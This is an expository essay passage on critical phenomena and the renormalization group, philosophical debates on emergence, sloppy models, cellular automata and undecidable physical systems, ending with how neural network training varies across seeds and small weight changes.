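The Migdal–Kadanoff approximation correctly predicts that a square grid has a magnetic phase while a chain does not, and that the correlation length follows a power law. Its numerical values for the square grid are poor. It gives a critical coupling of 0.305 instead of 0.441, which overestimates the critical temperature by 45 per cent, and its ν differs from the correct value of 1. Mean-field theory is less accurate on both, giving a critical coupling of 0.25 and ν = ½. In three dimensions, though, Migdal–Kadanoff gives ν ≈ 1.07, which is further from the true value of 0.63 than the mean-field ½.

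In *Lecture 6*, Kawashima (2024) works through a version that moves fewer links at a time, changing the scale by an infinitesimal amount at each step. It gives the exact critical coupling but only improves ν to 1.33. Getting the critical temperature right therefore doesn't guarantee the right exponent, and there is no obvious way to refine the method further.

Other approximations give different critical points. Stanford University's *The Migdal Recursion Formula* drops the unwanted couplings and obtains 0.609, while notes from the University of Mississippi combine the diagonal couplings with the main one and obtain 0.507. On a triangular grid, replacing each group of three spins with one that points in the majority direction gives ν ≈ 1.13, and a more careful version gives 0.95. This is close to 1, but according to MIT's notes, the agreement is probably accidental.

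### How the details fade

A full calculation has to keep track of many couplings: between neighbours, along diagonals, between more distant spins and so on. Near a fixed point, one can combine them into new variables, each of which changes at its own rate. If a step enlarges the scale by a factor b, then

u′ = b^y u,

where u measures how far one combination is from its value at the fixed point. If y is positive, the combination grows and physicists call it relevant. If y is negative, it shrinks and they call it irrelevant.

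The two-dimensional Ising model has only two relevant combinations. One measures the distance from the critical temperature, with y = 1, and the other is the magnetic field, with y = 15/8. Ten doublings of scale multiply the first by 1,024. They would divide a third combination with y = −2 by about a million, so two magnets that started with very different values of it would be almost indistinguishable at the larger scale.

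The renormalization group explains universality by showing that materials with different microscopic couplings start at different places but have the same exponents if they flow towards the same fixed point. The relevant combinations of couplings determine these exponents. For example, β = (d − y_h)/y_t in d dimensions, where y_t belongs to temperature and y_h to the field. In two dimensions, β = (2 − 15/8)/1 = 1/8. In three dimensions, y_t is about 1.587 and y_h about 2.482, so β is about 0.326.

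Unlike the critical exponents, the critical temperature depends on a material's microscopic details. The critical coupling is 0.441 on a square grid and 0.275 on a triangular one, but the exponent ν is 1 on both. Engineers who need to know the temperature at which steam and water become indistinguishable therefore still have to measure it in water.

Irrelevant details also fade gradually as the scale grows. In three dimensions, the slowest to fade has y ≈ −0.83, so each doubling of scale removes less than half of it. This helps explain why Levelt Sengers and colleagues had to set β to 0.35, clearly different from the value for the Ising model, to put their five fluids on one curve. Their data extended to 5 per cent from the critical temperature, where the patches are small and many details remain.

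Measuring closer to the critical point is difficult because the fluid becomes so compressible that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom. A probe a millimetre high then averages over quite different densities. Experimenters made use of the uneven density by shining light through the fluid and working out its properties from how the beam bent. They held the temperature steady to 20 millionths of a degree and found exponents close to the Ising values.

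### Which details still matter

When forces are short-range, the exponents usually depend only on the number of dimensions of the material and the number of directions in which its order parameter can point.

| Type of system | Example | β |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, up or down | very thin magnetic layers | 0.125 |
| Three dimensions, up or down | fluids, magnets with one preferred axis | 0.326 |
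| Three dimensions, any direction in a plane | superfluid helium | about 0.35 |
| Three dimensions, any direction | magnets with no preferred axis | about 0.37 |
| Each part interacts with very many others | ordinary superconductors, except extremely close to T_c | 0.5 |

Real magnets often fall between these types. If the atoms only slightly prefer one axis, a magnet approaching its critical temperature behaves at first like the type in the fourth row, then like the type in the second row when it is very close. Impurities and strains in the crystal can also hide the true exponent. Magnets are therefore less convenient for testing universality than their simple models suggest.

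Physicists can also calculate exponents without choosing a particular material or grid. In a method called the conformal bootstrap, they assume that a critical system looks the same when rescaled, even by amounts that vary from place to place, and then rule out exponents inconsistent with this. According to *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024), the method has given the most precise exponents for the three-dimensional Ising model. They agree with simulations and with renormalization-group calculations. For superfluid helium, however, *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) reports that a very precise experiment disagrees with the calculations in the fourth digit.

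These calculations are not proofs. In *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, Reehorst (2026) points out that earlier studies checked separate points and could have missed allowed values in between. He proved bounds that cover whole regions, and they imply that β lies between 0.286 and 0.372, which excludes the mean-field value of ½. But his proof assumes a range for a related exponent, and nobody has proved that the three-dimensional Ising model has the required symmetry. In *E pluribus unum*, the mathematician Terence Tao likewise describes the rigorous foundation of universality as incomplete in some cases.

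### Does the explanation need an infinite magnet?

The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that explanations of universality work differently from ordinary derivations. Suppose someone calculated the exponent for xenon and then for water from the forces between their molecules. Both answers would be 0.326, but the agreement would still look like a coincidence. To explain it, one has to show that the differences between the two fluids don't affect the exponent. The renormalization group shows this, which a complete list of molecular positions does not.

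Batterman also holds that the explanation requires an infinite system, and his best argument is mathematical. All the thermal properties of a magnet follow from a sum of terms of the form e^(−E/kT), with one term for each arrangement of its parts. In the Ising model, a finite magnet has finitely many arrangements, and a finite sum of smooth positive terms has no jumps or kinks. A finite magnet therefore has no perfectly sharp transition, and its correlation length can't become infinite. If the theory of finite systems contains no phase transitions, it is hard to see how phase transitions could reduce to it.

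At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1937, Hendrik Kramers pointed out that a sharp transition requires something infinite. According to Kadanoff, who heard the story second-hand, the participants then voted on whether statistical mechanics could describe the liquid state, and split evenly.

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield replies in *Less is Different* (2011) that emergence and reduction are compatible. In a companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), he defines emergence as novel and robust behaviour, and reduction, roughly, as deducing one theory's results from another's. A phase transition can then be both emergent and reducible. It is novel compared with anything a few atoms do, and physicists deduce it by letting the number of atoms grow towards infinity. Butterfield's strongest point is that the new behaviour appears before that limit is reached. As a finite magnet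 gets larger, its magnetisation changes more and more steeply near T_c, until no instrument could distinguish the curve from one with a sharp corner. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) notes that, on his view, some cases of emergence involve no limit at all.

John Norton, another philosopher, distinguishes an approximation, which describes the real system inexactly, from an idealisation, which is an imaginary system that someone studies in its place. An approximation can exist without a corresponding idealisation. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows. Zero is therefore approximately right for very large spheres, although there is no infinitely large sphere whose ratio is zero. Norton argues that physicists can treat infinite limits in phase transitions the same way, as statements about large finite systems.

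The size of the error supports Butterfield and Norton. In a finite sample, the correlation length can't exceed the width of the sample, so the transition blurs over a temperature range of about (a/L)^(1/ν) times the critical temperature, where a is the spacing of the molecules and L is the sample's width. For a centimetre of water, that range is about two parts in a trillion of the critical temperature, or a billionth of a degree. This is over 10,000 times smaller than the smallest temperature change the thermostat in the fluid experiments could control, and gravity blurs the transition far more. On a computer's grid of 64 by 64 spins, the blur is about 1.6 per cent and easy to see.

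Details also don't need infinitely many steps to fade. A centimetre of fluid allows about 25 doublings of scale, enough to shrink even the slowest-shrinking irrelevant combination by a factor of almost two million. Batterman can answer that theorists find the value 0.326 by studying a fixed point that only an infinite system can reach. But this seems to be a fact about how they calculate the number, and it doesn't follow that water must be infinite to have nearly that exponent.

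Batterman is more convincing about the irrelevance of details. Woodward's account left the explanation of why details don't matter to physics, and near a critical point physicists have a detailed one. But that explanation comes from applying the laws of the parts and removing the parts step by step, so it is a kind of reduction. Critical points are therefore cases of weak emergence, even though a list of molecular positions would explain them poorly.

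### Sloppy models

Scientists often use models with dozens of uncertain parameters for systems far from any critical point, and some of these models predict well anyway. Machta, Chachra and colleagues proposed in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) that the reason resembles universality. In many models, a few combinations of parameters control nearly all the predictions. They call these combinations stiff and the others sloppy.

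Suppose a mixture contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances that decay at rates a and b. The fraction left after time t is ½(e^(−at) + e^(−bt)). If both rates are 1 per hour, 36.8 per cent remains after an hour. Raising both rates by a tenth reduces the amount left by 9.5 per cent, while raising one by a tenth and lowering the other by a tenth changes the amount left by only 0.5 per cent. An experimenter whose measurements are accurate to 1 per cent could therefore find the average rate, which is stiff, but would learn little about the difference between the rates, which is sloppy.

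For larger models, the team used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predictions change when the parameters do. Each eigenvalue of the matrix belongs to one combination of parameters, and a large eigenvalue means that the combination is easy to infer from data. They compared five models:

- particles that hop at random along a line
- the Ising model
- radioactive decay
- an artificial neural network
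- a chain of proteins that passes signals inside a cell.

In every case the eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and those in the published graph span a factor of ten billion. Measuring a parameter combination at the bottom of that range would take ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest one. The predictions are about 100,000 times less sensitive to that combination than to the stiffest, because sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. Earlier work had found similar patterns in 17 models from systems biology.

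The hopping model shows how such a spread can develop. In each time step, a particle stays where it is or jumps up to three places left or right, with a probability for each of the seven outcomes. After one step, an observer can measure all seven probabilities equally well from where the particles land. If the observer waits for more steps before looking, two combinations of these probabilities become easier to measure: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, and their average drift. A third, how quickly the particles spread out, slowly becomes harder to measure. These three combinations are the quantities in the standard diffusion equation. The remaining combinations affect only the finer shape of the cloud of particles, and they become harder to detect much faster.

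Machta and colleagues studied the Ising model on a 64 by 64 grid at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins. They hid half of the spins, then half of the remainder, and so on, and asked how well an observer could infer the original parameters from the spins still visible. The temperature and the field stayed almost as easy to infer as before. The eigenvalues for the other parameter combinations shrank by factors of about 2, 8 or 32 at each stage. The combinations that stayed measurable were the relevant ones in the renormalization group.

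Both models became sloppy only when the observer could no longer see every jump or every spin, so coarse observation explains the spread in their eigenvalues. The protein model has no comparable gap between small and large scales, so its similar spread might have a different cause. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, suggest that the world is understandable because simple theories are hidden inside complicated processes in this way. The models they review make that plausible, but a similar pattern of eigenvalues doesn't establish a common explanation. The eigenvalues also depend partly on how the modeller defines the parameters, including their units.

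A combination of parameters is sloppy only for a particular set of predictions. A biologist might fit a model to a cell's normal behaviour without knowing how fast each of two proteins acts, because only their combined effect shows in the data. If a drug then blocks one of the proteins, the prediction depends on the rate of the other, which the earlier data hardly constrained.

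## Cellular automata and systems with no shortcut

Gases, flames and magnets all have known large-scale laws, but scientists may have written most about the systems they could understand. Other systems might have no large-scale law, so that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Cellular automata, grids of cells that follow a fixed rule, are a good test of this idea because their rules and states are known exactly.

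### Rule 110 and the Game of Life

The simplest automata, called elementary, consist of a row of cells that are either black (1) or white (0). At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. This is one of them:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
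|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered the rules by reading the outcomes as a binary number. Here 01101110 is 110, so this is rule 110. From one black cell, it produces these rows:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0000001 |
| 1 | 0000011 |
| 2 | 0000111 |
| 3 | 0001101 |
| 4 | 0011111 |
| 5 | 0110001 |
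| 6 | 1110011 |

The three cells in the middle of step 5 are white because each was black at step 4 and had two black neighbours. In longer runs, small structures move across a regular background and collide.

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life in 1970. It uses a two-dimensional grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Under these rules, a row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical forever. A glider, made of five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

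### Computational irreducibility

Some automata have shortcuts. Rule 22 makes a cell black only if exactly one of the cell and its two neighbors was black at the previous step. If the row starts with one black cell, the number of black cells at any even step is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the step number's binary form. The number 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary, so step 1,000,000 has 2⁷ = 128 black cells. Finding that count by running the automaton would take about a trillion cell updates. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) shows that the work of counting the black cells grows only with the logarithm of the step number.

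In the 1980s Wolfram proposed that most complex-looking automata have no such shortcut. Finding the state of one after a million steps would require running it for a million steps or doing an equally long calculation. He called this computational irreducibility, and argued that it is common in nature and explains why physicists find complex systems so hard. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld call the definition "somewhat loose", because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer.

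The idea has its best support in rule 110. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The moving structures carry the data, and their collisions process it. Universality puts a strict limit on prediction:

1. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.
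2. A programmer can translate any program into a starting row for rule 110, so that a certain pattern appears only if the program stops.
3. An algorithm that could always tell whether that pattern will appear would solve Turing's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

This argument concerns an unlimited future. For a fixed number of steps, t, running the automaton always gives the answer, so the question is whether a faster method exists. Complexity theorists have proved that no method can drastically shorten certain long computations, and rule 110 can run these without losing much speed. So no method can predict step t from every starting row in a time that grows only with the number of digits in t, as the shortcut for rule 22 does. But this result applies only to the hardest starting rows, and it allows modest savings for every row. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that after 21 steps of rule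 110, many 21-cell patterns can no longer occur, so continuing requires only about 3 per cent of the full table for blocks of that size.

For most other rules there is no proof. Wolfram's best-known example is rule 30, whose centre column looks random when the starting row has a single black cell. In 2019 he offered prizes for settling whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in it, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least about n operations. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that stays one colour, and lists ruling out repeating columns with both colours as the next step. The paper on rule 22 leaves open whether rule 30 has a similar shortcut.

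### Searching for large-scale laws

Even if the details of an automaton have no shortcut, some coarse-grained description of it might. Israeli and Goldenfeld first reported a systematic search for such descriptions in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). For each rule, they did the following:

1. They divided the row into blocks of N cells.
2. They chose a way of giving each possible block a single colour.
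3. They ran the rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks.
4. They checked whether the new colour of the middle block depended only on the old colours of the three blocks.

If the check succeeds, the blocks form a simpler automaton with its own rule. The closure is exact because it holds for every starting row. Blocks of four cells and two colours give 65,534 colourings to try, each with 4,096 sets of blocks to check. A second search, which allowed more colours, merged two kinds of block and then made any further mergers the check required.

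They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both.

Rule 146 is a good example because it produces random-looking patterns. It makes a cell black only if the three cells were 001, 100 or 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all its cells were black. A short argument shows why this works:

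1. Suppose that three neighbouring cells are black. Each was in the middle of 001, 100 or 111 one step earlier.
2. These three groups overlap, and the only way to fit them together is 11111. A run of three black cells therefore comes from a run of five.
3. By the same reasoning, the five came from seven, and the seven from nine.
4. So a block is black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

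That is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends. We can therefore predict that a run of 1,000 black cells in rule 146 will disappear after 500 steps, whatever surrounds it. But if the starting row is random, a block is still black after 15 steps only if 33 neighbouring cells all started black, which has a chance of about one in nine billion. So we can soon use the large-scale law to predict only that there are no solid black blocks, and not the random-looking pattern that made rule 146 seem complex. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, either.

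Rule 110 is irreducible in the sense that some questions about it are undecidable, but its simple coarse-graining is trivial, as Israeli and Goldenfeld said themselves. The rule can never produce the pattern 01010, so they gave that pattern one colour and every other five-cell block another. Under the resulting law, the first colour vanishes and never returns. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 becomes "a much simpler predictable system", which is true only in this weak sense.

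They found a better case in a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. When its cells are grouped in pairs and its rule is completed in one natural way, it has a four-colour description in which nothing ever changes. This description records only three kinds of persistent structure. They also gave an artificial example to show that a universal system can, in principle, have a predictable coarse description. Each cell holds two independent symbols, one following rule 110 and the other rule 128. The whole system is universal, but an observer who looks only at the second symbol can easily predict how that symbol changes.

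Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised to find so many coarse-grainings, because the check imposes far more conditions than there are choices to make. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules passed, compared with about one in 16 million random four-colour automata. They explained the difference by arguing that the rule for large blocks is far from random. For blocks of four, its table contains 16,384 bits, all determined by the eight bits of the original rule. They conjectured that, because of this simplicity, nearly every automaton has a coarse-graining at some large enough scale. Their experiments support the conjecture, but they could not prove it. A law like the one for rule 110 would be enough to satisfy it.

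Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven cells. They estimated that the original method would have taken about 10²⁷ years. Their method abandons a colouring as soon as it breaks the rule, and it ran on a laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules for which earlier searches had also found none. It is still unknown whether those 16 have any.

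These results show that a system can have a predictable large-scale description even when its details are irreducible. They don't refute irreducibility itself, because they provide no shortcut for predicting individual cells. The predictable features also may not be the ones people care about.

The search also required exact closure. The pressure of a gas would fail that test because of freak arrangements of molecules. A rule can fail it and still have a statistical law, as rule 30 does. Under rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour if the cell or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. Suppose fair coin tosses set the colours in the starting row. Whatever colours the cell and its right neighbour have, the left neighbour is equally likely to be black or white, so the new colour is too. Extending the argument along the row shows that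 the new colours are also independent. About half of the cells will therefore be black at every later step, even though nobody knows a shortcut for computing the colour of any one cell.

### Undecidable magnets and materials

Universal automata also lead to a more serious problem, in which the large-scale quantity itself has no general method of calculation. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, showed this for the magnetisation of an infinite Ising model at its lowest energy:

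1. They designed small blocks of spins that have the lowest energy only when the spins on one side relate to those on the other by an automaton's rule.
2. They tiled the plane with these blocks, so that each row represents one time step. A magnetic field along one edge sets the first row.
3. They added large blocks that point all one way if a cell is black and all the other way if it is white.

The large blocks dominate the magnetisation, so we can infer the long-run share of black cells from it. No algorithm can compute that share for every starting row of a universal automaton, so none can compute the magnetisation of every such magnet from its couplings and the field.

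In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved a similar result about quantum materials. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material from its lowest state to the next, and materials with a gap behave very differently at low temperatures from those without one. For every whole number n, they constructed a grid of particles with simple forces between neighbours. The grid has a gap if a universal computer eventually stops on input n, and no gap if it runs forever.

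The grid's lowest-energy state contains the history of the computation. A tiling pattern divides the plane into squares of ever larger sizes, and each square contains a copy of the computer with limited space to run. If the program stops, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy. An infinite plane has infinitely many such squares, so a simpler state with an energy gap above it becomes the lowest. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result to chains of particles.

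Gu and colleagues conclude that even a complete theory of the smallest parts might not be enough to derive macroscopic laws. This conclusion depends on what "follow" means. The magnetisation of each infinite magnet follows from the parts in the sense that the couplings fix it, but for at least one such magnet, the value cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If reduction means deduction, as Butterfield defined it, then reduction fails for that magnet, although the magnet has no powers beyond those of its spins.

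The undecidability proofs don't apply to finite systems. A ring of 100 black or white cells has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible states, so it must start to repeat itself within that many steps. Someone with enough time could check every state and answer any question about the ring's future. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) argues that it can also be undecidable whether anyone can know in advance which large-scale variables will matter, but only in an infinite system.

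The difficulty remains in finite systems. Physicists usually learn about very large samples by extrapolating from smaller ones, which works for an ordinary magnet because its blurred transition sharpens at a known rate. Suppose the computer in one of Cubitt and colleagues' grids stops after a trillion steps. Grids too small to hold the whole computation appear to have no gap, while much larger ones have one. No general formula can give the size by which any change must have happened, because anyone who had it could simulate a grid of that size and solve Turing's problem. But the forces in these grids were designed to carry out a computation, and nobody has shown that an ordinary material behaves this way. The results rule out a general method for finding large-scale laws, but they give little indication of how often physicists will fail to find such a law.

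### Bedau and Dennett on the Game of Life

In 1997 Mark Bedau used the absence of shortcuts to define weak emergence. In his original version, a large-scale property is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the parts and their starting state, but only by simulation. One example is the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. It grows into a large, disorderly cloud and settles down after 1,103 steps, leaving 116 live cells, including those in six escaping gliders. Nobody has found a way to predict this outcome from the original five cells without running the rule.

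An advantage of Bedau's definition is that emergence doesn't depend on anyone's surprise. A person who has watched the R-pentomino a hundred times still can't derive its outcome except by simulating it. But the definition is hard to apply to a single case, since anyone can now look up the answer, 1,103 generations. It makes more sense for a whole class of starting patterns, but then it relies on claims about irreducibility that are often unproven. It also excludes too much for some purposes. A few lines of algebra give the pressure of a gas, so pressure would not be weakly emergent in this strict sense, although it is under the broader definition that allows a new description as well as simulation.

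Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) instead used the Game of Life to illustrate the shortcuts that do exist. Listing every cell in one frame of a 1,000-by-1,000 grid takes a million bits. If the grid contains only a glider, about 24 bits are enough to describe it: 20 for the glider's position and four for its direction and stage. The shorter description also lets one quickly predict that the glider will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps.

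Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data more efficient than listing every detail. The description can be imperfect. Predicting from gliders, for example, is fast but risky, because debris can destroy a glider. Two observers might choose different patterns, one simpler and the other more accurate, and Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which was right. He mainly wanted to defend beliefs and desires as real patterns in human behaviour.

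A critic such as Kim could reply that only the cells cause anything and the glider is just a convenient summary. Dennett's view gives the glider no extra causal power, but it explains why the summary is more than a matter of taste. Predictions based on an imaginary "square glider" would all fail. This test is weak, however. Knowing that 01010 never appears in rule 110 also shortens a description slightly, and few people would call that a discovery about the rule's large-scale behaviour.

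### Measuring emergence

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a numerical test for causal emergence. It uses effective information, which measures how much knowing a system's present state helps predict its next state if an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. A large-scale description shows causal emergence if it has more effective information than the small-scale one.

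Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. If it is in A, B or C, its next state is equally likely to be any of those three, and if it is in D, it stays there.

1. If an experimenter starts it in each state equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four. This is an uncertainty of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
2. Someone who knows the starting state still has an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits in three cases out of four, and none in the fourth. The average is 1.19 bits.
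3. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.
4. Now merge A, B and C into one state, M. M always leads to M, and D to D, so setting each equally often gives 1 bit.

The coarse description has 1 bit and the detailed one has 0.81 bits. The gain is real in one respect, because the merger removes unpredictable noise.

Critics object that the comparison changes the weights given to the states as well as the description. Setting M and D equally often means choosing D half of the time, whereas the detailed calculation chose it a quarter of the time. If the experimenter instead chooses D half of the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the detailed description also has exactly 1 bit. The apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of weights. Hoel's side can answer that each description needs its own natural set of interventions, but what counts as "equally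 often" depends on how the states are divided. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Dewhurst asked in the title of a paper whether this kind of causal emergence was "neither causal nor emergent".

The measure also gives an odd result for deterministic systems in which no two states lead to the same next state. The present state of such a system fully determines the next, so no coarser description can score higher. Molecules obeying Newton's laws form such a system, so the pressure of an ideal classical gas would not be causally emergent, although it is one of the most useful large-scale quantities in physics.

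In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Rosas and colleagues use closure instead of comparing levels against each other. Let Z be a large-scale variable of a system X. Z has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the entire past of X does. To define causal closure, they group histories that give the same forecast for Z, first using the histories of X and then those of Z alone. Z is causally closed if both methods give the same groups. McKenzie described these two criteria as closure for prediction and for control. A third criterion, computational closure, requires the process by which Z changes to be a coarse-graining of the process by which X changes.

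One of their examples is parity, whether the number of black cells is odd or even. Under rule 150, a cell becomes black if one or all three of the cells made up of itself and its two neighbours were black. On a ring, each black cell contributes to three new cells, so the parity never changes. Under rule 60, a cell becomes black if it and its left neighbour had different colours. Each black cell then contributes to two new cells, so the total is always even after the first step. Parity is therefore perfectly closed in both rules, however complicated the row becomes.

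Parity also shows how much the measures can disagree. On a ring of five cells, rule 150 never sends two states to the same state, so the full description has 5 bits of effective information and parity has only 1. Parity meets the closure criteria for a self-contained large-scale process, but it is not emergent by Hoel's measure. The closure criteria, however, do not distinguish useful variables from useless ones. A row's parity gives an observer no information about where its black cells are, and a variable that never changes also meets the criteria.

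Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, respond by making the choice of measure explicit. They define emergence as an improvement in a stated property under a stated coarse-graining, which must be of a permitted kind and do more than rename things. In one example, merging 450 points into nine groups makes one network denser, more clustered and more efficient, but makes another worse on all three measures. The definition helps researchers state claims precisely and keeps them from treating every loss of detail as emergence. But each field must still decide which properties count as improvements, so two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either making a mistake.

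## Training neural networks

Like a cellular automaton, an artificial neural network in training follows a rule that people wrote, and a computer can record every step. The rule can change billions of numbers at once. Nobody can predict the final value of any one of them, but the network's average error usually falls along a predictable curve.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

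The loss, L, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over many examples. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Gradient descent moves every weight a short distance the other way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

A network with two weights, a and w, shows how this works. Its output is u = aw, the right answer is 2, and the loss is ½(u − 2)². The gradient is (u − 2)w for a and (u − 2)a for w.

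1. Start with a = w = 1. The output is 1 and the loss is 0.5.
2. Both parts of the gradient are −1. With η = 0.1, both weights rise to 1.1.
3. The output is now 1.21 and the loss is 0.31.
4. Another step raises both weights to 1.187 and the output to 1.41, and the loss falls to 0.17.

Large models use the same procedure with hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Calculating the gradient over all the data at each step would be slow, so programmers usually use a small random batch of examples instead. One pass through the data is called an epoch. A random seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and any other random choices.

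Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers know the training rule exactly and can measure every weight at every step. The difficulty comes from the number of interacting weights. In the terms used for a gas, the weights are the microstate, and the loss could be one of the quantities that make up the macrostate.

### A change of 0.1 per cent in one weight

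Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of small networks to sort photographs into ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each pair shared a random seed, but he multiplied one weight in one of the networks by 1.001 before training. After 128 epochs, the two networks classified an average of 5.14 per cent of the test images differently, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs with different seeds. The experiment replicated a 2021 finding by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen.

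The source of the randomness hardly mattered either. When Jordan varied only the starting weights and kept the order and alterations of the images fixed, accuracy varied as much between runs as when he varied all three.

Overall accuracy was much steadier than the predictions for individual images. Across 60,000 runs of 64 epochs each, it averaged 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

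To test whether it helps to try many seeds and keep the best network, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of the difference between runs was luck with particular images.

The explanation resembles that of the insurer's steady total. Each image has its own chance of fooling a network, and the mistakes are nearly independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7 per cent another. If the two were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83 per cent. If ε_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong, independence implies that the variance of the error rate over n images is

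(1/n²) × the sum of ε_i(1 − ε_i).

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess is evidence of real differences between the networks. Jordan estimated that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

He also used a regularity called calibration to show why the variation has roughly this size. Suppose a task has two classes, cat and dog. Calibration means that, of the images that a share q of runs classify as cats, a share q really are cats.

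1. A run is wrong about such an image if it says cat and the image is a dog, or the reverse. The chance is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. Two runs disagree about it with the same probability, 2q(1 − q). The disagreement rate should therefore equal the error rate.
3. The variance of each image's result between runs is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. Over n images, the variance of the average is therefore the error rate divided by 2n.

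With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks and found that it predicted the variation very accurately. The result about disagreement also holds for more than two classes, which helps explain why pairs of networks with error rates of about 5 or 6 per cent disagree on 5 per cent of the images.

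Training runs sometimes differ in quality, as they did when Jordan stopped training early or adapted the language model BERT-Large to a new task.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation in true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image classes, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Ten image classes, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, a larger image collection | 0.12 | 0.034 |
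| BERT-Base, adapted to compare sentences | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, adapted to compare sentences | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Differences also appeared when the test images were unlike the training images. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs were almost equally accurate on new photographs, but their true accuracy on sketches had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, over seven times that for new photographs. How steady the average is therefore depends on the combination of training and test data.

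### When small changes matter

Training normally includes random choices at every step, which makes it hard to tell how much of the divergence comes from the starting point. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this randomness:

1. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen time.
2. They copied it and slightly changed the weights of the copy.
3. They trained both on identical batches in an identical order.
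4. They measured how different the finished networks were.

The main measure was the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises between two networks when one averages their weights in different proportions. If every mixture has a low loss, the two networks are in the same valley of the loss, whereas a rise in between means they ended up in different valleys.

Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had a much weaker effect after 0.5 per cent of training. After half of training, only very large changes, about 10 per cent of the scale of the starting weights, produced one. The network's sensitivity to these changes depends on its position in weight space.

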